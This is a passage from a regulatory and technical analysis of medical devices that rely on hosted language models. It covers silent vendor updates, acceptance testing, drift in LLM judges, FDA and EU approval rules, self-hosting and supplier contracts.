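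A test suite becomes less reliable when the manufacturer uses its results to choose what to try next, for example by rewording the prompt after each failure and rerunning the suite until something passes. Rerunning alone does not have this effect, because a vendor that never sees the test messages cannot fit its model to them. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. A team that released any candidate that passed the usual 5% significance test released one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

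Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good has a similar effect. Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five cases and wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of 5%. The manufacturer should fix the number of cases in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking.

The manufacturer can handle this by keeping development messages, which engineers may study freely, separate from sealed acceptance sets. Once engineers have studied the failures in an acceptance set, it becomes development data, and the repaired version needs a new set. The clinic can supply one, because staff already read every message within two working days. At 50 urgent messages a day, the manufacturer could collect 600 in about 12 days, although doctors would still have to confirm the labels.

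Errors also accumulate over the product's life. If the manufacturer expects ten updates and wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a harmful one, it can allow 0.5% for each, which takes about 1.9 times as many cases per test as allowing 5% for each. If the tolerance lets each update lower the share of urgent messages caught by 2 points, five updates could reduce that share from 98% to 88%, raising the number of missed patients from one a day to six. The manufacturer should therefore compare every update with the version it originally released, not with the previous one.

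### When the judge changes

A program can score the message-flagging app by comparing its one-word verdicts with the doctors' labels. If a later version also wrote a short explanation for the nurse, doctors could not read thousands of explanations after every update. Many teams have a second language model, called a judge, score such text. The judge is usually a hosted model too, so a lower score may mean the device got worse or the judge did.

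In the clearest example, *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge rescored 150 answers one day after first scoring them. It had originally labelled 75 of them "endorse". On the second day, it moved 24 of those to other labels and moved no other answers into "endorse". Random variation would probably have caused some movement in both directions. When a Claude judge rescored the same answers, its decisions on the "endorse" label matched its first ones 95.3% of the time.

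The measured influence of the pinned GPT-4o judge in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* changed more dramatically, falling from 1.18 to zero between May and June 2026. Each batch had only eight runs, and the researchers reached the model through a reseller, api2d. When they repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, DMXAPI, the effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs. The paper describes this test as a replication on the official API, but elsewhere says that nobody attempted one. The effect's return makes a lasting update by OpenAI seem less likely, and a fault or a substituted model at the reseller more likely. A manufacturer can avoid that uncertainty by buying access to its judge directly from the vendor.

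Openly upgrading the judge can also disrupt a comparison. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four datasets. Among Qwen3 models of increasing size, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement. Successive MiniMax releases showed no robust improvement.

The usual safeguard is a fixed set of answers that the judge rescores before each use. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), each of 12 judges scored the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives rules for acting on the result. If the new judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, the team should not use it. If the judge ranks the answers in a different order, the team has to rescore the old answers too. A correction is enough only if all the scores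 have moved together.

Researchers can also test whether such checks work by changing the judge on purpose. *Who Drifted* (2026) replaced the judge with a smaller model and, separately, told the judge to choose the lower of two neighbouring scores whenever it was unsure.

A medical device manufacturer should have doctors label the fixed answers, so that it does not measure one model only against another. The test record has to list the test tools, including the judge, so it should give the judge's model name, settings and scoring prompt.

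### From the alarm to a released version

The monitor raised two alarms on the clinic's quiet Tuesday. Suppose the manufacturer prepared two sealed sets of messages, A and B, each with 1,000 urgent and 2,000 routine messages, and stored the old model's answers to both when it released the product. The manufacturer's tolerance for urgent messages is 2 points.

The manufacturer opens a problem report and asks the clinic to read all unflagged messages since Monday at 20:00, the time of the last normal check. It then runs set A on the complete device. The old model caught 980 of the 1,000 urgent messages. The changed model misses 42 of those but catches 8 that the old one missed, for a total of 946. The standard error of the paired change is

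√(42 + 8 − (42 − 8)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 points

so the lower limit is −3.4 − 1.645 × 0.7, or about −4.6 points. The model fails the gate. On a normal day it would miss about 2.7 urgent patients instead of one.

The suite also helps explain why the app flagged only 42 messages that day instead of the usual 60. False alarms on the routine messages fell from 24 to 15 in 2,000, so the changed model would flag about 54 messages on a normal day. The update therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 18 missing flags, and the other 12 are probably due to a quieter day.

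The manufacturer turns off flagging, and staff continue to read every message on the day it arrives. Engineers study the failures, test new prompts on the development messages and freeze one candidate. On set B, the old model caught 981 urgent messages. The new prompt misses 14 of those and catches 10 that the old model missed, so the measured change is −0.4 points and the lower limit is about −1.2. The new prompt passes and also stays within the limit for false alarms. The manufacturer has to check whether a regulator must approve the new version before releasing it.

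The steps correspond to these clauses of IEC 62304:

| Step | What the manufacturer does and records | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Opens a problem report with the alarm times and the messages in doubt | 6.2.1, 6.2.2, 9.1 |
| Investigation | Runs set A, asks the vendor for the cause and writes a change request | 9.2 |
| Analysis | Reviews every hazard that involves the model's verdict | 6.2.3, 7.4 |
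| Approval | Approves the request for a new prompt | 6.2.4, 8.2.1 |
| Change | Gives the prompt a new version number and lists the tests to repeat | 6.3.1, 8.2.2 |
| Suite and gate | Runs set B on the whole device and records the flips, the lower limit and the tolerance | 5.6.6, 5.7.3, 8.2.3 |
| Release | Lists known faults and archives the new version with its stored answers | 6.3.2, 5.8 |

If the changed model had passed on set A, the table would have a gap. With nothing to repair and no reason for a change request, the manufacturer could close the problem report even though the device would behave differently from the approved version. A careful manufacturer could still write a change request to accept the vendor's change, attach the gate's result and give the configuration a new identifier. That would not satisfy clause 8.2.1, which requires approval before the change, but it would show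 an assessor who accepted the new behaviour and on what evidence.

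## When a vendor's change needs a regulator's approval

The repaired message-flagging app passed the manufacturer's own acceptance gate, but the manufacturer still has to find out whether it may sell the new version. Approval is a decision by a regulator, or in the EU often by a notified body, that a particular device may be on the market. A changed device can pass every re-verification test and still need a new approval. IEC 62304 doesn't define when one is needed, so that depends on each country's law.

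In the clinic's case, two changes raise the question of regulatory approval. The first was the vendor's update, which changed the device without the manufacturer's consent, and the second was a deliberate change to the system prompt. US and EU rules handle the prompt change fairly well because it was planned, but they are poorly suited to the vendor's update.

### The FDA's test for a software change

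The FDA usually clears moderate-risk devices through a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA cleared the app this way, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) under federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81 when the device is "about to be significantly changed or modified". That includes any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and any major change to the intended use.

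FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test into steps. Two kinds of change normally need only a record in the manufacturer's files: those that only strengthen cybersecurity, and those that only return the device to the specification of the version the FDA last cleared. For any other change, the manufacturer has to consider whether it

- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control,
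- calls for a new or different safeguard against such harm, or
- could significantly affect clinical performance that the intended use depends on.

A yes to any of these questions normally means a new 510(k). The manufacturer first decides whether to submit one based on a risk assessment, then tests the changed device and reconsiders the decision if the results are unexpected. After a silent update, testing comes first, because without a description of the change the manufacturer has little to assess until the results arrive.

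| Change to the app | Likely answer under the FDA's test |
|---|---|
| A vendor's update after which the app still passes the gate | Probably no new submission; the manufacturer records its reasons |
| The update in the worked example, which lowers the share of urgent messages caught from 98.0% to 94.6% | A significant effect on performance, so the manufacturer has to repair the app, stop it or seek clearance |
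| The new prompt, which catches 97.7% where the old model caught 98.1% | Probably no new submission, as a return to the cleared specification |
| A newer model, chosen because it misses far fewer emergencies | Probably a new submission, because large improvements count too |

The first answer depends on a 2-point tolerance that the manufacturer set for itself. The FDA might consider one extra missed emergency a day significant.

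The third answer is also debatable, because a reviewer could conclude that the new prompt returns the device to specification, since the overall rate is nearly the same, or that the device now fails different patients. The manufacturer's case is stronger if its original application stated a minimum catch rate, because the app then has a specification to return to. Even without a new 510(k), the manufacturer may have to report the repair to the FDA within ten working days as a correction that reduces a risk to health.

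The regulation seems to cover updates the manufacturer never planned, although a company could argue that the words "about to be" imply that it knows a change is coming. The FDA's test compares the current device with the version it last cleared, regardless of who caused the difference. Because the baseline is the last cleared version, several small updates can together require a submission even if none would alone.

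### What a PCCP can authorise

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes in advance. Congress gave PCCPs a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA reissued its final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists the three parts, which could look like this for the app:

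| Part | What it covers | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change | A later snapshot from the same vendor; a reworded system prompt that restores performance |
| Modification protocol | Data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures for each change | Sealed sets of clinic messages, the strict acceptance rule, the fallback if a version fails, notice to the clinic |
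| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together | The risk that several replacements in a row gradually lower the catch rate |

The manufacturer has little to write about re-training, because the vendor does it and doesn't share the details.

A PCCP would be most useful when a vendor retires a model. The FDA aims to decide on most 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the manufacturer's answers. Some vendors give less notice than that. Google gave 29 days for gemini-2.5-pro. A manufacturer that needed a new 510(k) and started work when the notice arrived could lose its old model before the FDA decided on the new one. With a PCCP, it would only have to complete its own protocol in that time. The clinic can supply a new set of urgent messages in about 12 days, so even 29 days might be enough.

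It is uncertain whether the FDA would authorise such a plan. Its guidance recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and "a later snapshot from the same vendor" describes a model that may not exist yet. The manufacturer could reply that the protocol specifies how well the finished device must perform, which is what matters. But the fixed suite may not test for problems that arise because a later model reasons differently or comes with a new safety filter. A narrow plan seems to have the best chance. It would keep the vendor, the form of the request, the one-word verdict and the intended use the same, and require the app to stop if the replacement failed.

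With a silent update, however, the manufacturer cannot complete the protocol before the change takes effect. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* advises companies to specify and validate their changes up front and then carry them out exactly as planned. If a manufacturer described the modification as "any change the vendor makes" and offered nightly monitoring as the protocol, the FDA would be authorising the use of untested versions on patients until the monitor raised an alarm. The guidance does allow automatic updates, but those follow a procedure that the manufacturer designed and the FDA reviewed.

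A PCCP can still cover the manufacturer's response. If the plan includes rewording the system prompt after an alarm, the manufacturer could release the repaired app as soon as it passed the gate, without arguing that the new prompt returns the device to specification. Adding a PCCP to a device already on the market takes a separate submission, so a manufacturer that wants one has to plan ahead.

### What the 2024 advisory committee said

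The FDA has recognized that device makers may not control their models. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for a committee of outside advisers, noted that devices may send queries to models that are not medical devices. It added that developers often intend these models to change rapidly, and that a different company usually builds the application.

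The committee met on 20 and 21 November 2024. The FDA asked it, among other things, how to monitor devices that query "external consumer-grade AI services". FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that the members acknowledged such devices are hard to evaluate when little is known about the model. They wanted applications to describe the underlying model, including whether it is "locked", and to propose post-release monitoring. They thought monitoring could matter most when the manufacturer knows least about the model, and that PCCPs were a useful framework to build on.

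This advice leaves the main difficulty unresolved, because a manufacturer that pins a snapshot could truthfully describe the weights as locked while the serving stack changes every week. Where information about a model is missing, the committee recommended finding ways to reduce the uncertainty and called for new tools to evaluate such models. It also referred to shared responsibility among manufacturers, health systems and health professionals. The summary doesn't list the model's vendor among them, although only the vendor knows when it has changed something.

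### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA released on 18 August 2026, directly covers vendors' updates. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states that it proposes no policy change and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Its questions show what the FDA is considering, but a manufacturer cannot rely on them in an application.

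Much of the paper concerns benchmarking, large-scale testing of the finished device outside patient care. According to Innolitics, which quotes the paper at length, pre-release results would become the baseline, and a modified device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". Tests could include whether a device recognises emergencies without raising needless alarms, and whether its answers stay consistent when testers repeat or reword a question. A vendor's own benchmark scores would not be enough, because the FDA would evaluate the device as patients and staff use it.

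If re-benchmarking starts only after a known modification, a silent update won't trigger it, just as it won't trigger IEC 62304's regression tests. If re-benchmarking is periodic, the harm depends on the interval. The update in the worked example causes about 1.7 additional missed emergencies a day. If the manufacturer re-benchmarked every 90 days and the update arrived just after one round, about 150 additional emergencies would be missed before the next. Monthly rounds would reduce that to about 50.

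Question 22 is about which changes a manufacturer may handle inside its quality management system, the written procedures and records it uses to control its work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options under consideration, which range from internal documentation, through PCCPs, to FDA authorisation before the manufacturer implements a change. Advance authorisation is impossible for a silent update. If the FDA required it anyway, the manufacturer would have to switch the app off at every confirmed change and wait for a decision. That might be the right rule for a device that fails its gate, but it would be harsh for one that passes.

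In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect changes initiated by the developer of a third-party model and evaluate their effect on safety. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. The question suggests that the FDA has no settled rule for silent updates, more than a year after it first issued its final guidance on PCCPs.

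Existing US quality rules have the same gap as IEC 62304. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative AI device may drift without a design change. Lenz thinks PCCPs could help but that the FDA may also have to amend the regulation. Lenz also criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine their acceptance criteria. Writing such requirements seems manageable for a narrow product such as the message-flagging app, since "catches at least 98% of urgent messages" is one, but it would be much harder for a chatbot that discusses any symptom.

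### A master file for foundation models

The discussion paper's most promising idea for hosted models is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) would send the FDA confidential information about it. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA already accepts master files for other components, and Innolitics reports that agency staff suggested one for a model in 2024.

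The FDA would like to see information including the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and "update notification commitments". If a vendor made and kept such a commitment, its updates would no longer be silent, and the manufacturer could start IEC 62304's change process as the standard intends. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the files as a way for model developers to take part in device regulation without becoming legally responsible for a particular device.

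How much this would help depends on details the FDA has not settled. A commitment to announce only new model versions would add little, since vendors mostly do that already. The commitment would also have to cover changes to the serving stack and safety filters, which vendors make often and seldom announce. A master file is also confidential, so the manufacturer might never read it, and the FDA could know of a model's typical failures while the manufacturer's own list of faults stayed empty. The file would not replace any of the manufacturer's testing either. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), it would not authorise the model for any use in a device, and the manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

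Vendors may also see no reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose", and in Question 25 it asks for ideas for making the files useful. Innolitics thinks a file could set a vendor apart from its competitors. That seems plausible for a company that wants hospital customers, but medical device makers are probably a small share of a large vendor's business.

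None of this is likely to become formal policy soon. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to key guidance only years later. The first PCCPs appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, so the FDA may again develop its position through individual decisions. A manufacturer whose device is built on a hosted model could then learn more from meeting the agency than from any published document.

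### Changes under the EU's Medical Device Regulation

In the EU, the procedure depends on the device's class under the Medical Device Regulation, which is separate from its IEC 62304 safety class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which puts it in IIb or III. The message-flagging app would probably be in IIb or III.

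For class III devices, Annex IX of the Regulation requires the manufacturer to get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The manufacturer informs the notified body of the planned change, and the body decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment (the EU's formal check before a product goes on sale) or only a supplement to its certificate.

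For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documents for a sample of devices. Annex IX requires these manufacturers to report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Notified bodies must also have their own procedures and contract terms for changes to a device's design, so much of what else a manufacturer must report depends on its contract with its notified body. Two manufacturers with similar apps could therefore have different reporting duties, which adds to the uncertainty Eidel described about which auditor a company gets.

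The term "significant change" comes from the Regulation's transitional rules. A device with a certificate under the older EU directives may stay on the market for a limited time, but only if its design and intended purpose do not change significantly. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, treats a change of algorithm as a typical significant change and a bug fix as a typical minor one. New weights released under the same model name resemble a changed algorithm. A server that rounds numbers more coarsely is harder to classify, since the algorithm is nominally the same but some patients get different verdicts.

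These procedures also assume that the manufacturer plans the change. After a silent update, it can only report a change that has already happened. The manufacturer would be wise to agree in the contract beforehand which acceptance gate results require a report, and whether the app may keep running while the notified body decides.

### Substantial modifications under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second test for medical devices that count as high-risk AI systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider, here the device manufacturer, did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

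This definition covers a change to the system after release, whoever made it, whereas the US regulation depends on someone being about to make a change. A silent update, which the manufacturer had not planned, would qualify if it pushed the app below the accuracy that the Act requires, but not if the app still met that and the Act's other requirements.

Article 43(4) has an exception that resembles a PCCP. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. A hosted model that the vendor replaces does not continue to learn in the usual sense, so the exception may not apply. The manufacturer could still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes foreseen and planned changes for all systems. It could argue that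 it foresaw later snapshots and planned a test for each one. This argument is stronger for an announced replacement than for an unannounced one, because a manufacturer can foresee that a vendor will change something without planning the change.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The earlier one applies to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, so a manufacturer of a triage product should check whether it falls under both. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

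### What vendors must tell companies that build on their models

The AI Act gives vendors duties too. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare and update documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the intended tasks, the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

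Neither Article 53 nor Annex XII expressly requires vendors to notify customers of updates. A vendor can comply by revising a document that its customers have to find and reread. The document's required minimum content also describes the model more than the service around it, so a vendor could change its routing or numerical precision without having to revise the document. Vendors that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to answering certain requests for further information within 14 days. Those answers could help a manufacturer investigate an alarm, but the manufacturer has to notice the change first.

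Article 25 comes closer to a notification duty. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that it needs notice of updates, since it cannot otherwise tell when a substantial modification has occurred. But Article 25 doesn't mention such notice, and a small manufacturer has little power to negotiate with a large vendor. The duty is also among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

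China's regulator starts from a stricter default. Its 2022 guideline on AI medical devices normally treats algorithm-driven changes as major, which means a new registration step. Changes that come only from additional training data count as major if performance changes significantly.

### Stricter approval or closer monitoring

The main policy choice, presented in Question 18 of the FDA's paper, is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for better monitoring afterwards. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments on the paper and describes their advice as widely varied. The comment deadline was 19 October 2026.

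Innolitics makes the fullest case for requiring less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Silent updates strengthen this argument because the study's results are weaker evidence about the model that answers patients a year later. Innolitics' clients would also benefit from a lighter application.

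Others want more information or clearer responsibility from the start. The American College of Radiology (ACR) told the 2024 committee that applications should be required to include detailed documentation of a foundation model's origins and training data. That would help a reviewer judge the first version, but it would not reveal later changes unless the requirement continued after release. In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the companies that make the tools are best able to evaluate them. With a hosted model, the necessary knowledge is split between the vendor, which knows what it changed, and the manufacturer, which knows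 which errors hurt patients.

Industry groups mostly resist new requirements. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' trade association, argued after the 2024 meeting that the FDA's current framework was "likely sufficiently robust" (RAPS, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*), and its comment on the 2026 paper again urges the agency to build on existing frameworks. That position is hard to reconcile with a quality regulation that requires verification after release only when the design changes. The Consumer Technology Association was less sure of the existing rules and asked the FDA in April 2025 to clarify what it expects of devices that use a third-party foundation model (CTA, 2025).

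The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports requirements that increase with risk, but warns that sharp lines between categories could lead companies to design products to avoid a category rather than to reduce the danger. The Chamber prefers task-specific tests to claims of general competence, and wants the FDA to consider needless alarms as well as missed emergencies. Its members include both device manufacturers and model providers, which have conflicting interests in who should detect an update and who should pay for it.

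A smaller study before release weakens the monitoring that is supposed to make up for it, which supporters of the trade tend to overlook. Monitoring compares a device with its baseline, and a smaller study measures that baseline less precisely. Suppose the app catches 98% of urgent messages, and the manufacturer later checks it on 1,000 new ones. If the original study also had 1,000 urgent messages, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. If it had only 200, the margin is about 2.1 points, and the manufacturer could overlook a drop that leaves one more patient a day with a missed urgent message.

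For a product that can miss a heart attack, it seems better to require monitoring in addition to a full study before release. Accepting monitoring in place of some pre-release evidence makes more sense for devices whose errors a clinician would catch in time, where a few weeks of undetected drift would do little harm. Lenz doubts that the FDA will allow much of this for either kind of device, since the agency has made similar offers before and been reluctant to follow through.

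## Keeping the model, or its effects, under the manufacturer's control

Neither the FDA nor the EU has a settled procedure for silent updates, so a manufacturer has good reason to keep them out of its device or limit the harm they can do. IEC 62304's change process works when someone knows about the change, the changed item can be identified, the effects are limited and repeating a test gives useful information. The table shows which of these conditions each measure restores.

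| Measure | Premises it restores | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Known change, identified item, and informative tests if the manufacturer accepts slower software | Often a weaker model; servers and staff | How far a change of model spreads |
| Supplier agreement | Known change and identified item, as far as the vendor reports them | Bargaining power | Faults that the vendor has not noticed |
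| Separating the model from clinical rules | Limited effects | A narrower product | Wrong facts that reach the rules |
| Runtime checks and fallback | None fully, but they shorten the harm | Staff time, sometimes a second model | Wrong answers that look normal |

### Self-hosting an open-weight model

A manufacturer that hosts its own model downloads published weights and runs them on servers it controls. It can record a checksum for the weights and a version number for every part of the serving stack. The model and serving stack then change only when someone at the manufacturer changes them, so clause 8.2.1 works as intended. The manufacturer can also use the slower calculations Thinking Machines developed, which give the same answer however busy the server is.

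A manufacturer that hosts the model itself can choose when to move to newer weights and can keep the old version running for comparison. Any verdict may still differ after the move, so the manufacturer has to repeat every test that involves the model.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn runs DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on a single on-site server with eight A100 graphics processors. The hospital's board, data protection officer, information security officer, works council and compliance department all had to agree. In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists gave the system a median of 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed. It is now a permanent service at the hospital, which has more than 10,000 employees. The system helps radiologists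 with text and makes no clinical decisions on its own.

The server took about three seconds to start an answer and generated about 25 tokens a second after that. If the message-flagging app used a model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, processing the clinic's 1,000 daily messages one at a time would take about 12 hours. A server can answer several requests at once, but the pilot never ran more than two at a time. Nowak and colleagues attribute the slow speed to the old hardware and expect newer, smaller models to run much faster.

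The manufacturer also takes over the vendor's maintenance work. The inference software, graphics drivers and container images all become SOUP, and a security patch to any of them may change the model's answers. Each patch therefore needs a change request and another run of the suite. If each clinic runs its own copy, the manufacturer has to stop the clinic's IT department from silently updating the server.

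Eidel doubts that a small company can match a large vendor's uptime. OpenRegulatory contrasts the vendors' specialist teams with a start-up that has one person looking after its servers part-time. Eidel's doubt seems right, and a stable week in Bonn is little evidence of stability over a whole year. But staff notice an outage immediately, so it is easier to handle than a silent update.

Using an open-weight model through another company's API doesn't give the manufacturer this control, because the host still runs the serving stack. Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes on such endpoints. Renting an empty server and installing the model on it gives the manufacturer much more control, although the cloud company still controls the hardware.

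### The gap in medical performance

The accuracy the manufacturer gives up depends on the task. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) presents a medical model that the Korean company NAVER built from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 for hospitals that run their own servers. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tests decisions about cancer treatment, *HealMed* (2026) medical questions in nine languages, and *BioStudyBench* (2026) the analysis of biomedical studies. Higher scores are better in every row.

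| Task | Best self-hostable model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' questions (*KMed-31B Technical Report*) | 59.2 | 69.2 |
| Difficult health conversations (*KMed-31B Technical Report*) | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| Decisions from published cancer cases (*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*) | 0.325 | 0.372 |
| Questions in lower-resource languages (*HealMed*) | 60.0% at most | 84.0% |
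| Biomedical studies, with data and tools (*BioStudyBench*) | 81.3% | 94.7% |

NAVER's model scores highest on difficult conversations, but the scores are not adjusted for answer length, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. The report also compares it with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which their developers have since replaced. In the cancer study, the better closed model cost 5.5 times as much as the open one and recommended contraindicated treatments more often.

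A model can score well overall and still have a weakness that matters for safety. *InclusionMed* (2026) ranks the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sixth of 22 models on five health benchmarks. But the model scored 21.0 on questions about safety and ethics, against 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, and 30.0 on psychiatry, against 70.2. None of the five benchmarks mainly tests help for patients, so this comparison is indirect evidence about a product that reads patients' messages.

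The most encouraging result for self-hosting comes from a narrow task. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model, after further training, matched a leading hosted model at extracting information from radiology reports. The small model ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Sorting messages into "urgent" and "routine" is also a narrow task, and the clinic produces labelled examples every day. A manufacturer could train a small model on these examples and put it through the same acceptance gate as the hosted one.

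If the self-hosted model is slightly worse than the hosted one, which is safer depends on how fast the manufacturer notices silent updates. Suppose the hosted model catches 98% of the 50 urgent messages a day and the self-hosted one catches 97%. The self-hosted model then misses about 180 more patients a year. Suppose also that one silent update a year makes the hosted model miss 1.7 more patients a day, as in the worked example. If the manufacturer notices and repairs the app after 30 days, the update causes about 50 more missed patients, so the hosted model is still safer. The self-hosted model is safer only if the update goes unnoticed for more than about 107 days.

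Auditors are therefore right to insist on full control if the manufacturer has no monitoring, but possibly not if it checks every night. The calculation leaves out the chance of a much worse update, and including it would favour self-hosting.

### What a supplier agreement could add

A manufacturer that stays with a vendor can try to get notice of changes by contract. ISO 13485 (ISO, 2016), the standard for device makers' quality management systems, requires manufacturers to evaluate and monitor their suppliers and keep records of the results, which could include results from the nightly monitor. Clause 7.4.2 also calls, "as applicable", for a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making a change that affects whether the purchased product meets the specified purchase requirements. US rules have incorporated the standard since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality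 Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

A clause that requires the vendor to give notice of changes affecting the purchase requirement depends on how the manufacturer writes that requirement. If the requirement is only "access to the named model", the vendor can change the model's numerical precision and still meet it. If the requirement is "catches 98% of urgent messages", the vendor can't tell which changes would break it, because it has never seen the test messages. The clause would work better if it listed the kinds of change that require notice, such as changes to weights, precision, sampling software, safety filters and default settings.

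| Term | What it would give the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to run the suite before the change reaches patients |
| Parallel running | Old and new answers to the same fresh messages |
| Change log | A date and description for the problem report and the SOUP record |
| Audit rights | A way to check that the vendor reports what it promised to report |

Parallel running seems the most valuable of these terms, because it lets the manufacturer keep using the old model, which a silent update would remove. The clinic needs 12 days to receive enough urgent messages for the acceptance gate if the tolerance is 2 percentage points, or 48 days if it is 1 point. Sixty days of parallel running would cover either period and leave some time for doctors to confirm the labels.

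In their published policies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not promise advance notice of every change to the serving stack. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, but such contracts are usually confidential. A small device maker should ask for advance notice and keep the reply, even if it is a refusal, because an assessor may want to know how the company controls its supplier.

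Anthropic could not have given notice of its August 2025 faults under any agreement, because it did not yet know about them. A vendor that reports only changes it considers important would also have left out the routine load-balancing change that made one of the faults worse. The manufacturer therefore still needs its own monitor. The contract could at least require the vendor to report such faults once it finds them, with the dates and the share of requests affected.

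Eidel also warns that demand for better paperwork could create "certified" hosts with excellent contracts but worse service. That risk is real if assessors look mainly at the contract. A manufacturer can protect itself by putting these hosts through the same acceptance gate as any other.

### How UpDoc separates conversation from dosing

A manufacturer can also accept that the model may change and give it less to decide. UpDoc, a device for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the clearest public example. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). In June 2026, the company described it as the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models (UpDoc, 2026), a claim that McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* attributes to the company.

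FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the product into a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application, which contains a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's instructions.

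The FDA's summary doesn't specify what each service does. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the service names and the company's patents that the language model turns conversation into structured facts and ordinary code calculates the dose. If so, the greatest danger is that the model passes wrong facts to that code, since it doesn't calculate the dose itself.

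The company's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists several safeguards:

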